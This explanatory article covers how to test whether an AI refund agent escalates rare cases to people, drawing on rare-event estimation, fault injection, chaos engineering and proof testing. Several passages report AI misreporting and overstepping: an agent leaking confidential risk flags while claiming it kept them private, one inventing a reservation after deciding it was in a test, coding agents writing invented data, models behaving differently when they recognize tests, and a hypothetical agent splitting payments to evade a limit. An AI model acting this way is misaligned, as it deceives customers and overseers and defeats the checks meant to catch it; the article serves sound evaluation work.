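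Noise is still a serious problem for the new method. In a test with a small story-writing model, one prompt led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. With 14,336 samples, direct sampling would have found no toxic stories in about 84% of attempts, whereas the best version of the new method found none in only 3%. The typical error of one attempt with that version was still about 1.6 times the probability itself, which made it 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. The version that sorted answers only by how toxic they already were was less than half as efficient as direct sampling. The better versions sorted early fragments by the model's internal activations, which carry more information than the first few words do.

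Liu and colleagues report smaller errors than Angell and colleagues' method produces, both here and on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The exact ranking is uncertain because the story results come from 40 attempts with a very wide spread, and the harmful-request results come from only five. Some harmful answers were also fairly common. In one category they made up 2.6% of answers, so 1,024 direct samples would have contained about 26.

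The advantage is clearer when the definition of failure changes. The researchers lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic and reused their old samples. Estimates from the best versions stayed within a few percent of the reference value, while those from the two importance sampling methods were about 60% too low at the loosest threshold. A shop that had counted only payments as missed escalations could likewise re-score its saved runs if it later decided to count promises of money too.

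### Splitting inside the model, and retraining it to fail

Two other methods from 2026 reach much rarer, though simpler, events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applies adaptive multilevel splitting to Wu and Hilton's small models, setting each level according to the scores of the current samples. Each sample is a set of internal activations, and its score is the gap between the chosen token and the strongest alternative. The method discards samples that score below each level, copies the rest, and shifts the copies slightly so that they differ.

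Its ranking depended on how the researchers penalized errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation won because it tended to overestimate. For a shop worried about large losses, overestimating may well be the safer mistake. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a tester with a real agent wouldn't have. Splitting inside the model may reach some activations that don't correspond to any text a customer could type.

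In September 2026, Yang, Mittal and colleagues retrained the model itself to create the skewed version used for importance sampling (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). Training rewards the model for moving towards the rare event and penalizes it for drifting too far from the original. The penalty adapts when the importance weights become too uneven. The final estimate uses fresh samples and exact importance weights.

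The team tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text, because the true probability is then fairly easy to calculate. For words that GPT-2 produced between once in 10 million and once in 100 million texts, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation used for training. It was at most 35 times as efficient for three words in a fixed order, and 11 times for three words in any order. For more common events, training took more computation than it saved. For a sequence that appeared in 1 of every 390 texts, the whole procedure took about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling.

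| Study | What varies at random | Event | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The prompt | One token comes first | More accurate for the same number of model runs |
| Angell and colleagues | The answer | A harmful answer | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Parulekar and Liu | The prompt, through its activations | One token comes first | Not given as a ratio |
| Yang and colleagues | The answer | Certain words appear | Over 800 times for the rarest single words, up to 35 times for three words |
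| Liu and colleagues | The answer | A toxic story | About 2 times for the best version |

Estimates improve most for events that a computer can recognize with certainty and that testers know how to encourage. Missed escalations fit this description less well, because an agent can reach one by many routes.

### How often the situation arises

Most of these estimates apply to one prompt. The shop needs to know how often its agent misses triggers across all the requests it receives:

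misses per request = Σ (share of requests with this situation × chance that the agent misses it)

The sum covers every situation that should trigger escalation. Here is an invented example.

| Trigger | Share of requests | Chance of a miss | Misses per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund over the limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| False parcel weight | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 2 |
| False weight, found after the agent has promised the money | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 5 |

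With 100,000 requests a month, the agent misses a trigger about every six weeks. Only the top row needs a rare-event estimator, and it accounts for about one miss in 700. In the bottom row, 25 direct runs are enough to measure the chance of a miss to within a fifth. It is harder to realize that the situation exists and to work out how often it arises. If the shop's guess at that frequency is a third of the true figure, its estimate of total misses will be less than half the true total.

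The top row could still matter to a company with a billion requests a month, which would see ten of those misses, or to one that a single wrong payment could ruin. A company of ordinary size would probably do better to collect more kinds of triggers than to measure the miss rate for one kind to six decimal places.

Importance sampling can in principle account for both sources of rarity in one calculation. The tester makes both dangerous requests and the agent's mistakes more common, then multiplies the two correction weights. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations in which a simulated user writes the other side, where the weight is a product over all the model's turns. They have not tested the formula, and long conversations could make its estimates very noisy. If one conversation's weight is 1.5 times another's at each of 20 turns, its final weight is more than 3,000 times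 as large.

Even a good estimate would cover only noticing and deciding, so the ticket queue and the refund team would still need their own tests.

### A score for nearness to a miss

None of these experiments let a model escalate to a person, and no published study appears to have estimated missed escalations with any of these methods. The main thing still needed is a score that measures, during a run, how close the agent is to missing an escalation.

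Yang and colleagues point out that the perfect score would be the chance that the run will eventually fail, given everything that has happened so far. Calculating it exactly would mean solving the original problem, but a rough substitute can be enough. In their example, an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data. Because it can't delete anything without issuing a delete command, a score for that command would guide the search towards every such failure. It would also favor attempts that are blocked for lack of permission, which wastes some samples but otherwise does little harm. A score that leaves out one route to failure is more dangerous, as in the split payments example.

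For the refund agent, the obvious score is the probability that its next action is a payment instead of a ticket. In a test with a planted trigger, any payment before a person has decided is a miss, so the score doesn't favor harmless runs. It also covers an agent that pays the 900 dollars in smaller amounts. However, the probability may stay near zero until just before the agent pays. The splitting method works better with earlier signs, such as a draft message that promises the money or a plan that doesn't mention the parcel's weight. The score also wouldn't detect an agent that neither pays nor opens a ticket, so the shop would need a separate test for that.

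The payment log should decide whether a run counts as a miss. Many of the studies of harmful answers used another model as the judge, and judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly reports a miss in 1 of every 1,000 good runs, and real misses occur once in a million runs, about 1,000 reports will be false for every real one, however many runs are sampled.

Weighted ensemble sampling looks like the easiest method to try first. It only requires pausing a run and continuing it several times from the same point, whereas importance sampling requires the exact probability of every token, which companies often don't reveal for their models. For an agent, each continuation needs its own copy of the conversation and the simulated shop, including the shop's database and any payments already made. Otherwise, one copy's refund would show up in another copy's records.

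A first experiment should use a miss that is common enough to check. Suppose an open model misses a planted trigger about once in 1,000 runs. In 100,000 direct runs, it would miss about 100 times, which is enough to estimate the true rate to within 10%. The tester could then make 50 separate weighted ensemble estimates from 5,000 runs each. Direct sampling with 5,000 runs has a typical error of 45%, so weighted ensemble helps only if its error is clearly smaller, after accounting for the compute used to copy and score the runs.

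## Whether a planted trigger stands in for a real one

The agent's miss rate on planted triggers, however precisely the shop measures it, applies to real triggers only if the transport assumption holds and the agent does no worse in real use. To check that, the shop has to look for differences between the test and real use. Those differences can make the agent look better or worse than it is.

### Faults without their usual surroundings

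Gabrielson's article for AWS gives the example of a C program that requests memory with the function malloc and, on the rare occasions when malloc fails, calls a second function, malloc2. A tester can intercept the call to malloc and make it report a failure, but malloc2 then runs on a machine with plenty of memory. When malloc fails in real use, the machine has probably run out of memory, so malloc2 may fail too. If malloc2 uses slower disk storage, other programs may be competing for the same disk. A tester could run the program on a machine with little memory, but it is hard to make memory run short just when the fallback code runs.

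The refund shop's tests have the same gap if they make the inspection record unavailable in a single chat. A real outage would affect every chat at once, and perhaps the ticket queue too. Passing the test is decent evidence about the agent's decision, but little evidence about the handoff or the people who receive it.

A test can also lack something the real system has. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. In one test, an agent handling a refund correctly recognized that the customer's risk rating required a supervisor. The policy required the agent to email its supervisor but gave no address. The agent asked the customer for the address twice, then wrote the escalation into its reply to the customer, including the confidential risk flags, and reported that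 it had kept them private. The disclosure was the agent's mistake, but a test without an address can't show whether the agent would have completed the handoff if it had one.

The two institutes also ran the same scenarios with the same models in environments they built separately. On the six Singaporean scenarios, one model met every criterion in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's environment and in 21 of 60 in Korea's. The other two models scored about the same in both. A shop can therefore expect a test copy of its systems, however carefully built, to sometimes produce different results from the live ones.

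### Which injected faults resemble real ones

Researchers in software reliability have measured how well injected faults imitate residual faults, the programming mistakes that survive testing and reach users. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. Up to 72% of the injected faults were unrepresentative, because the tests that programmers rerun after each change always caught them, and mistakes that obvious would seldom have reached users. *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study of one database system, found a much lower share, 15%.

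Planted triggers can be too obvious. If a shop's warehouse software already rejects a parcel weight of zero, the agent will never meet one, and a test that includes zero weights makes the agent look better than it is. The shop can run its planted triggers through its existing checks and discard any they reject. This takes little work, but the remaining triggers are harder, so the agent's score will probably fall.

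Real faults are also harder to notice than many injected ones. Natella, Winter and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, put over 10,000 bugs into components of ten programs and recorded which errors reached the rest of each program. In 45.8% of experiments, the components passed on wrong data without warning, and most of the wrong values were only slightly off. The refund agent, for example, might see a camera parcel recorded at 700 grams instead of 760. No agent could catch that error from the weight alone, so the shop needs some other safeguard.

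Who or what writes the faults also matters. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared two language models with a rule-based tool by having each put faults into the same 20 functions of the computing service in OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services. The language models' faults crashed the service in six and five cases, and the rule-based tool's faults crashed it in one. The rule-based tool caused seven silent failures, in which an operation reported success but left something unusable, while the language models caused two and four. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a team using a language model to write its planted triggers should check whether it gets too many obvious cases and too few subtle ones.

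### Replaying real incidents

The best way to make injected faults realistic is to base them on events that have happened. In *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls*, Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2020) built a tool called PHOEBE that records the errors an operating system returns to a program in normal use. It then injects the same errors more often. For example, if an error naturally occurs once in a million calls, PHOEBE might raise its rate to 1 in 100. The injected errors are of a kind that really occurs, but they appear without their usual causes.

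After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI similarly turned the failures it had observed into tests, and found that improving on those tests also led to safer behavior in production. This is encouraging evidence that gains on planted cases can carry over to live use.

OpenAI also uses a method it calls Deployment Simulation, which takes recent ordinary conversations, removes the older model's reply, and has the new model write another. The company can use the share of bad replies as a forecast and compare it with the real rate after release. In the GPT-5.4 study, some kinds of bad behavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. Deployment Simulation had predicted the direction of those changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

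Replay works less well for rare triggers. If 1 request in 10,000 is a trigger, a replay of 100,000 requests contains only about ten. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* still calls traditional tests crucial for situations that rarely occur in real traffic.

The shop could therefore keep every trigger its refund desk has handled, along with every known missed escalation, and rebuild each one as a test. It would have to save the warehouse record and payment history as they stood at the time, and remove customers' personal details. These tests would cover only kinds of trouble that have already occurred. And if a replay starts after the old agent opened the warehouse record, the new agent is given the false weight, so the test can't show whether it would have opened the record itself.

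### Evidence the agent never saw

Suppose the ticketing tool returns "success" but opens no ticket, and the agent relies on that false message to tell the customer that a colleague will be in touch. The agent ignored a warning only if it had looked in the queue and seen that the ticket was missing; otherwise it never received one.

*SSCBench* measures this difference. For each injected error, the researchers specified what evidence would contradict it and confirmed that an agent could find that evidence before acting on the error. They then recorded whether and when each agent saw the evidence. They tested five models on 120 shop and airline cases from τ-bench, for a total of 1,191 runs.

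In one of the four kinds of fault, the airline's tool reported that it had changed a booking but left it as it was. An agent could discover this by reading the booking again. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of the 141 runs with this fault in the main analysis. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged booking. It saw the booking in the other 44, but in only 17 of those before it first used the false report. Of these failures, only those 17 can support a claim that agents ignore contradictory evidence.

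The models differed enormously in when they saw the unchanged booking.

| Model | Runs | Before using the report | Afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Agents saw the contradiction in time in 57 runs and still relied on the false report in 17 of those, or 30%. In the 84 runs where they saw the contradiction too late or not at all, they relied on the report every time. The comparison doesn't prove that seeing the booking made the difference, because models that check more often may also be more careful in other ways. But the overall failure rate of 72% combines two weaknesses. An agent that never checks its work may only need to be told to, but that won't help an agent that reads the booking and repeats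 the error anyway.

Agents can also miss a fault when the evidence is in plain view. For another kind of fault, the researchers moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight. Both dates arrived in the same tool result, and agents relied on the wrong one in all 149 runs.

A matched control can separate these explanations. In 56 pairs of runs, the researchers compared the unchanged booking, which contradicted the false report, with one altered to agree with it. Agents relied on the report in 47 runs with the unchanged booking and in all 56 with the altered one, so the contradiction helped in only about nine runs. In a separate comparison, removing an interface cue that prompted agents to reread the booking raised reliance on the false report from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. If the shop's test system has such a cue and its live system doesn't, the test could badly underestimate how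 often agents will rely on false reports.

Matched controls double the number of runs, and people have to read at least some of them. *SSCBench*'s human reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether an agent had relied on the error. A language model given a description of the fault was much less accurate, wrongly reporting reliance in 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the error.

### The same error in a different form

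How an error reaches an agent can also change what the agent does. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with the same errors in different parts of the conversation. Some errors, such as denied access, could not be fixed, so the right response was to stop and tell the user.

Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of these cases when the error appeared in the tool's reply, where errors normally appear. It stopped in only 2% when the researchers deleted the failed call and attached a note to the remaining conversation that described the failure and told the model to inform the user. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. A smaller Llama model stopped in 0 of 60 cases when the failed call was deleted, even though the attached note also included "Do not call any tool again."

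Most of the other models were much less sensitive. Without the two Llama models, average results were nearly identical for the two positions of the note. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may well behave differently. But a shop can't tell in advance whether its model is sensitive.

Woo and colleagues also tried the better form of the note with a coding agent whose data service refused it access. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, one model reported the problem in 67% of runs and another in 50%, and in the rest they wrote a results file with invented data. These are the outcomes that matter for escalation, though each percentage comes from only six tasks.

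The remedy is to copy real error messages exactly, put them at the same point in the conversation, and test each trigger in every form the live system uses. Each form needs its own runs. If a refusal can reach the refund agent in three forms, and the shop wants to show a failure rate below 1% for each, it needs 299 clean runs of each form, or 897 in total. Splitting 299 clean runs among the three forms would show only that the failure rate for each is below about 3%.

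### Agents that recognize a test

Current models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use, and asked whether each came from a test. A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Because the researchers asked directly, these scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what models consider unprompted.

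Counting an agent's remarks about being tested is a poor way to measure how often it recognizes a test, because the remarks can become rarer while recognition improves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, recognized 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. In other cases, remarks become more common. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that they rose from 20% to 80% during training.

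It is less clear how much recognition changes behavior. OpenAI writes that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Both findings can be right, because research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The doubt still has practical consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would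 be unreliable.

Recognizing a test can make an agent look worse, although the usual worry is that an agent behaves better when it knows it is being watched. In the 720 runs by the Singaporean and Korean institutes, agents rarely said explicitly that they were in a simulation, and did so only in a flight-booking scenario. In one run, the booking site wouldn't open. The agent reasoned that it was in a test environment, made up the reservation details and added the flights to the calendar. Baek and colleagues note that it did this instead of trying the site again. Inventing a reservation for a real customer would be a serious failure to escalate, but the agent might not have done it if it had believed the site was real.

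The shop can check its planted triggers by mixing their transcripts with ordinary ones and asking the model to sort them. The same agent should produce both groups, because Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those from other model families. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages didn't remove this bias. The choice of questions also matters, since questions that worked well for one model did little better than chance for others.

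If the model can tell test transcripts from real ones, the shop still needs to find out whether signs of a test change how often the agent escalates. It can run the same trigger with and without an obvious sign, such as a customer named "Test User". It would need about 200 runs of each version to detect a fall in the escalation rate from 90% to 80%. The agent may still react to signs that the testers didn't think to include.

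### Practiced triggers and new ones

If the shop plants false parcel weights every month and revises the agent's instructions after each miss, the agent will get better at catching false weights, and its score will rise even if it is no better at recognizing other reasons to stop. Training on HiL-Bench, where every task has a gap, carries a similar risk. Suppliers may cause the same problem without the shop's knowledge. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that what models learn about tests during training may make them behave more safely, even if they never mention being tested.

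Woo and colleagues showed how badly a method can work on cases its designers haven't seen. Their software used written rules to recognize an error's type from its wording. They finalized the rules before looking at a benchmark called ToolMaze. On the benchmark's explicit errors, the rules led to the right guidance in 29.8% of cases, the wrong guidance in 3.9% and none in the rest. A language model should generalize much better than a list of rules. But if the researchers had adjusted the rules to ToolMaze first, a high score there would have been weak evidence that the rules would work on the next set of error messages.

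Testing on new examples of false weights can't reveal this problem, so the shop should keep whole types of trigger out of training and out of any revision of the instructions. For example, it could reserve for testing all cases in which somebody asks for a refund to a different bank card. If the agent catches 96% of new false weights but only 60% of the reserved types, 60% is the better forecast of how often it will catch a trigger nobody has thought of.

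The number of reserved types matters more here than the number of cases. If the agent handles every case in three reserved types, under the zero-failure bound it could still fail on up to 63% of new types. With ten reserved types, the limit is 26%. Both figures assume that the reserved types are a random sample of those the shop will meet, which nobody can guarantee. The agent also gets no practice on the reserved types, and each type stops being a fair test once someone uses its results to revise the agent, so the shop has to keep creating new ones.

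### Comparing test results with live rates

The shop can also check its tests against live records, and it doesn't need any real triggers to start. The agent has to open the warehouse record to notice a false weight, so the shop can compare how often the agent does this in tests and in ordinary refunds. Suppose it opens the record in 95% of test runs but only 70% of comparable live refunds. The test then overstates the agent's chance of noticing a false weight, and if the agent opens records no more often when a weight is false, it will miss at least 30% of false weights. A large shop could measure this in a day. It can also compare false escalations by checking whether the agent escalates replayed requests as often as it did live.

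Comparing the miss rates themselves takes much longer. Suppose the test predicts a miss rate of 5%, but the real rate is 10%. To detect the difference reliably, the shop would need to know the outcomes of nearly 200 real triggers. At 100,000 requests a month, that many would arrive in about two months if 1 request in 1,000 were a trigger, but would take well over a year if 1 in 10,000 were. Someone would also have to search the cases the agent didn't escalate for misses.

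## Exercising the path in live service

The shop can also run drills on the live path. A drill sends a case through the real queue to the real refund team, so it can expose problems that a test copy of the shop's systems would not contain, such as an expired login or a missing manager. Operators of dangerous industrial plants have long tested their standby equipment this way, and safety engineers have a simple formula for how often to do it.

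### Proof tests

A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years. If it seizes, nobody notices until it has to close. Operators therefore check it on a schedule. The term for this in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, is proof testing.

Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per month and a test takes place every T months. On average, a fault appears halfway between two tests and stays until the next one, so it disables the equipment for T/2 months. The share of time that the equipment is out of order is then:

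average unavailability ≈ λ × T/2

Suppose the refund path develops 0.02 hidden faults a month, or about one every four years. Its average unavailability would be 0.12 with yearly tests and 0.01 with monthly tests. If triggers arrive at random times, the same shares of them would occur while the path is broken. The lowest of the four grades in IEC 61508 requires an average unavailability below 0.1, which yearly tests would not achieve. To reach 0.001, the shop would have to test every three days.

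Lundteigen and Rausand derive the formula in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. They assume that faults arise at a constant rate, that λ × T is small, that the test finds every fault, and that each repair is quick and leaves the equipment as good as new. On the yearly schedule, λ × T is 0.24, which is not very small, so the exact calculation gives 0.11 instead of the formula's 0.12.

The formula is also meant for equipment that the plant seldom needs. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that the expected number of demands between tests should be far below one, so that a test finds the fault before a real emergency does. A shop with ten triggers a month and monthly tests would expect ten demands between tests. An average fault would last half a month and spoil five cases. A daily test would find about 85% of faults before a trigger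 did, and three tests a day about 95%, which is feasible for a dummy ticket but not for a full drill.

Proof tests are worth running even though most find nothing, because nobody knows in advance which month a fault will arrive. At 0.02 faults a month, the shop would run about 50 clean monthly tests, on average, before one failed, and a manager could easily take those clean results as a reason to stop testing.

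More frequent tests do little to reduce the agent's own mistakes. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that the IEC 61508 measure was designed mainly for hardware that breaks and gets repaired, whereas software is better modelled as having a constant chance of failing each time it is used. An agent that misses 5% of triggers will still miss 5% just after a test. The whole path then fails on about 6% of triggers if everything else is tested monthly, and still on 5% if everything else is tested hourly.

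### Tests that find only some of the faults

In practice, tests are often incomplete. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that testing would destroy some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, and that others can't be tested while the plant is running or without endangering workers.

HSE gives a worked example of a valve with invented fault rates. Operators can test the valve fully only when the plant shuts down, which happens every four years. With those tests alone, the valve's average unavailability is 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals just over half of its faults and lowers the unavailability to 0.015. Doing the partial test every hour would only lower it to 0.014, because the remaining faults can still go undetected for up to four years.

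The same thing happens if the shop relies on dummy tickets. Suppose that three quarters of the refund path's faults are in the ticketing software, where a monthly dummy ticket finds them. Only a yearly drill finds the others, such as a manager who no longer has authority over large refunds. Average unavailability is then 0.75% from the software faults plus 3% from the others, or nearly 4%. Sending the dummy ticket daily would still leave it at 3%, so the shop should put its next hour of effort into a second drill each year.

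### Chaos engineering

Proof tests check whether standby equipment works when needed. Chaos engineering causes a small fault in a live service and checks whether users notice. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the method, describes it as an experiment with a control group. The table compares Netflix's standard example, the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching, with an experiment the refund shop could run.

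| Step | Netflix | Refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a measure of normal operation (the steady state) | Videos that users start each second | Refund requests settled correctly within a day |
| State a hypothesis | Users can still start videos when the bookmark service fails | When the inspection record is unavailable, the agent pays nothing and opens a complete ticket |
| Inject a limited fault | Calls to the service fail for 1% of users, and another 1% serve as a control group | The record is unavailable in 1% of chats, and another 1% serve as a control group |
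| Set a stop condition | Too many users in the test can't start a video | The agent pays without the record, or 20 tickets are waiting |

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how Netflix tested its live service against failures. A program called Chaos Monkey switched off randomly chosen servers throughout the working week. Once a month, Netflix also rehearsed the loss of an Amazon region, one of the three groups of data centres it relied on. It couldn't switch off Amazon's region, so it redirected users as if the region had failed. Engineers changed the system hundreds of times a day, so they soon lost confidence in old results and automated the experiments to keep repeating them.

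Netflix later built a platform for more precise experiments, partly because engineers had less confidence in fallbacks that rarely ran. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) reports that the platform found several badly set time limits. It also found fallbacks that, when used, showed that a service mattered more to the business than its owners had intended. In one experiment, the platform delayed a service by about 900 milliseconds. Requests piled up until the program calling that service had no capacity left, and for a while the program served the fallback to everyone.

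To protect users, the platform ran experiments only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers were at work, and together they could affect at most 5% of a region's traffic. The platform also monitored video starts every second and stopped any experiment that did too much harm. Working hours are a sensible time to start, but a desk that has drilled only on weekdays has not tested its weekend staff, and the San Francisco blackout that stranded Waymo's cars happened on a Saturday.

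The refund shop would have more trouble than Netflix with the first and last steps. If ten triggers a month go wrong among 100,000 requests, the share of requests settled correctly falls by a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice. The shop therefore has to measure results among the chats with the injected fault. It also can't rely on complaints to decide when to stop the test, because they may arrive days later, and customers may never report a mistake in their favour.

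Netflix's experiment platform never automatically tested the least-used services. It gave each service a priority score and ran only experiments with a positive score, but a service scored zero if fewer than 0.1% of requests had used it in the past week. A company that copied this rule would never automatically test an escalation path that it uses for 1 request in 10,000.

Engineers disagree about whether to run these experiments in live service. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of what practitioners have written, found several who considered live experiments too risky and preferred to use a separate copy of the system. Others argued that the main benefit comes from live service, because test environments behave differently. The review concludes that live experiments are generally preferable when testers can control the fault. In the refund shop, testers can control a missing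 inspection record but probably not a wrong parcel weight, which could remain in the records after the experiment.

### Google's exercises and Chubby's planned outages

Netflix's experiments mostly test software. Google has also used an annual exercise called Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, to test whether its people and paperwork function in an emergency. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, the company's reliability engineers founded the programme in 2006.

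*Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside the programme, describes many faults that no software test would have found. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the call, but the line held only 40. During another call, one caller put the line on hold, and the hold music played to everyone else.

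In another exercise, Google simulated an earthquake by taking down a data centre near its headquarters and cutting off the campus. The system for approving internal requests switched to a backup, but all the important approvers were on the campus, as were the only people who could appoint others. A refund desk would have the same fault if only the absent manager could name a deputy. During a simulated power cut, a data centre needed a large amount of diesel for its generators, but nobody there could find the documented procedure for emergency spending, and an employee offered to put the six-digit bill on a personal credit card.

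Google also deliberately interrupts a service when it has been too reliable. Chubby is a lock service, which programs on different machines use to agree on, for example, which of them may change a shared file. The worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams began to build services that couldn't work without it, and those services failed when it did. Google's engineers therefore set a target for Chubby's availability, and they take it offline in any quarter when real failures haven't used up the permitted downtime. A target of 99.95%, for example, would allow about 65 minutes of downtime a quarter. These outages expose unsafe dependencies soon after teams create them, while the teams still remember what they built. Google's *Service Level Objectives* recommends the same approach for other services whose users have come to expect more reliability than was promised.

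A planned Chubby outage tests the services that depend on Chubby, not Chubby itself. If a shop's refund agent has run for a year without interruption, other teams may have come to depend on it in the same way. For instance, the finance team might base its weekly report on the agent's notes and realize it depends on them only when they stop.

### Avoiding the fallback, or running it all the time

In an article for AWS, Gabrielson questions whether a rarely used path should exist at all and suggests alternatives. A team can put the effort into making the main path more reliable, or let the program that made a request handle the failure, usually by retrying. The team can also deliver data before it is needed. Amazon's servers, for example, receive their access credentials in advance, and the credentials stay valid for hours, so a short failure of the delivery system has no effect.

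When a second path is unavoidable, Gabrielson recommends running both paths all the time. The service would query both sources for each answer and sometimes use one, sometimes the other. Gabrielson calls this failover instead of fallback because neither source is reserved for emergencies. A fault in either source then shows up during normal operation.

In *Reliability, constant work, and a good cup of coffee*, MacCárthaigh takes this further with systems that do the same amount of work whatever happens. One Amazon system checks whether customers' servers are healthy. A checker watching 10 servers might still send 10,000 results, 9,990 of them dummies, so that a mass failure adds no load. MacCárthaigh concedes that the method can be wasteful, for example when a website that needs 100 servers at peak times runs them all night.

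Safety engineers have a good reason to keep an idle backup. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a control system fills a storage tank, and a separate sensor and valve stop the flow if the tank is about to overflow. The shutdown valve can only stop the flow, so it can't take turns with the control system. Making the control system more reliable would help, but without the backup, the tank would still overflow whenever that system failed, and this could cause an explosion.

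The backup also has to be independent. Lundteigen and Rausand analyze a system of three sensors that needs two of them working. If a tenth of each sensor's faults affect all three at once, those shared faults cause about 87% of the system's unavailability. Adding a fourth sensor of the same kind would do very little about them.

The two arguments apply to different parts of the refund shop. A refund worker does the same job as the agent, so the shop can give both ordinary cases every day, as Gabrielson recommends. A hard limit in the payment software, which blocks any refund over 200 dollars without a person's approval, is more like the shutdown valve. It should work even when the agent is wrong, so it needs to be separate from the agent and have its own proof tests. It should also add up payments on the same order, or the agent could get round the limit with five smaller payments.

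### Four drills for an agent

These methods suggest four drills for the shop. Each uses a different part of the path.

| Drill | Noticing | Deciding | Handoff | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a random share of ordinary cases to people | No | No | Yes | Yes, on ordinary cases |
| Send a tagged test case through the live path | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switch the agent off for a shift | No | No | No | Yes, including staffing |
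| Repeat planted triggers after a model change | Yes | Yes | The ticket's contents | No |

In random routing, software outside the agent picks 1 request in 1,000 and instructs the agent to hand it over, even if the agent could settle it alone. The agent writes a ticket as it would for a real trigger, and a refund worker decides. With 100,000 requests a month, this produces 100 tickets and costs $500 of staff time. The shop would reach 299 handoffs in three months, however rare its real triggers are.

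About three of these tickets go through the queue each day, so somebody who compares tickets sent with tickets received would notice within a day or so if the queue stopped working. The drill can't measure the agent's judgement, because the software triggers the escalation. Most of the tickets it sends the team are about T-shirts, so the shop should send some on to the manager who approves large refunds.

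Routing too many ordinary requests to the desk can make real triggers easier to miss. If the software picked 1 request in 100, the desk would receive 1,000 ordinary tickets a month and ten real triggers. Only about 1% of tickets would then contain a problem, and people tend to miss rare problems even when they are looking for them.

A shop could borrow MacCárthaigh's idea and keep the desk's workload constant by sending it 40 tickets every day, adding ordinary cases when there are fewer than 40 triggers. On a day with 30 triggers, the software would add ten ordinary cases. This would cost 6,000 dollars a month and still wouldn't protect the desk from thousands of tickets at once.

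**Tagged test cases.** The shop creates a customer account and an order, plants a false parcel weight, and has a tester ask the live agent for a refund. The case carries a tag that neither the agent nor the refund team can see, but the payment software detects it and moves no money. Of the four drills, only this one runs from the agent's first look at the record to the manager's decision. At 5 dollars of staff time each, 299 cases would cost about 1,500 dollars, plus the testers' time.

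The tag can itself cause harm. If the payment software fails to recognize it, the shop pays a fictitious customer, and if a real order is tagged by mistake, the person who placed it gets nothing. The shop should therefore start with a 1-dollar order and check the bank records before trying a 900-dollar one.

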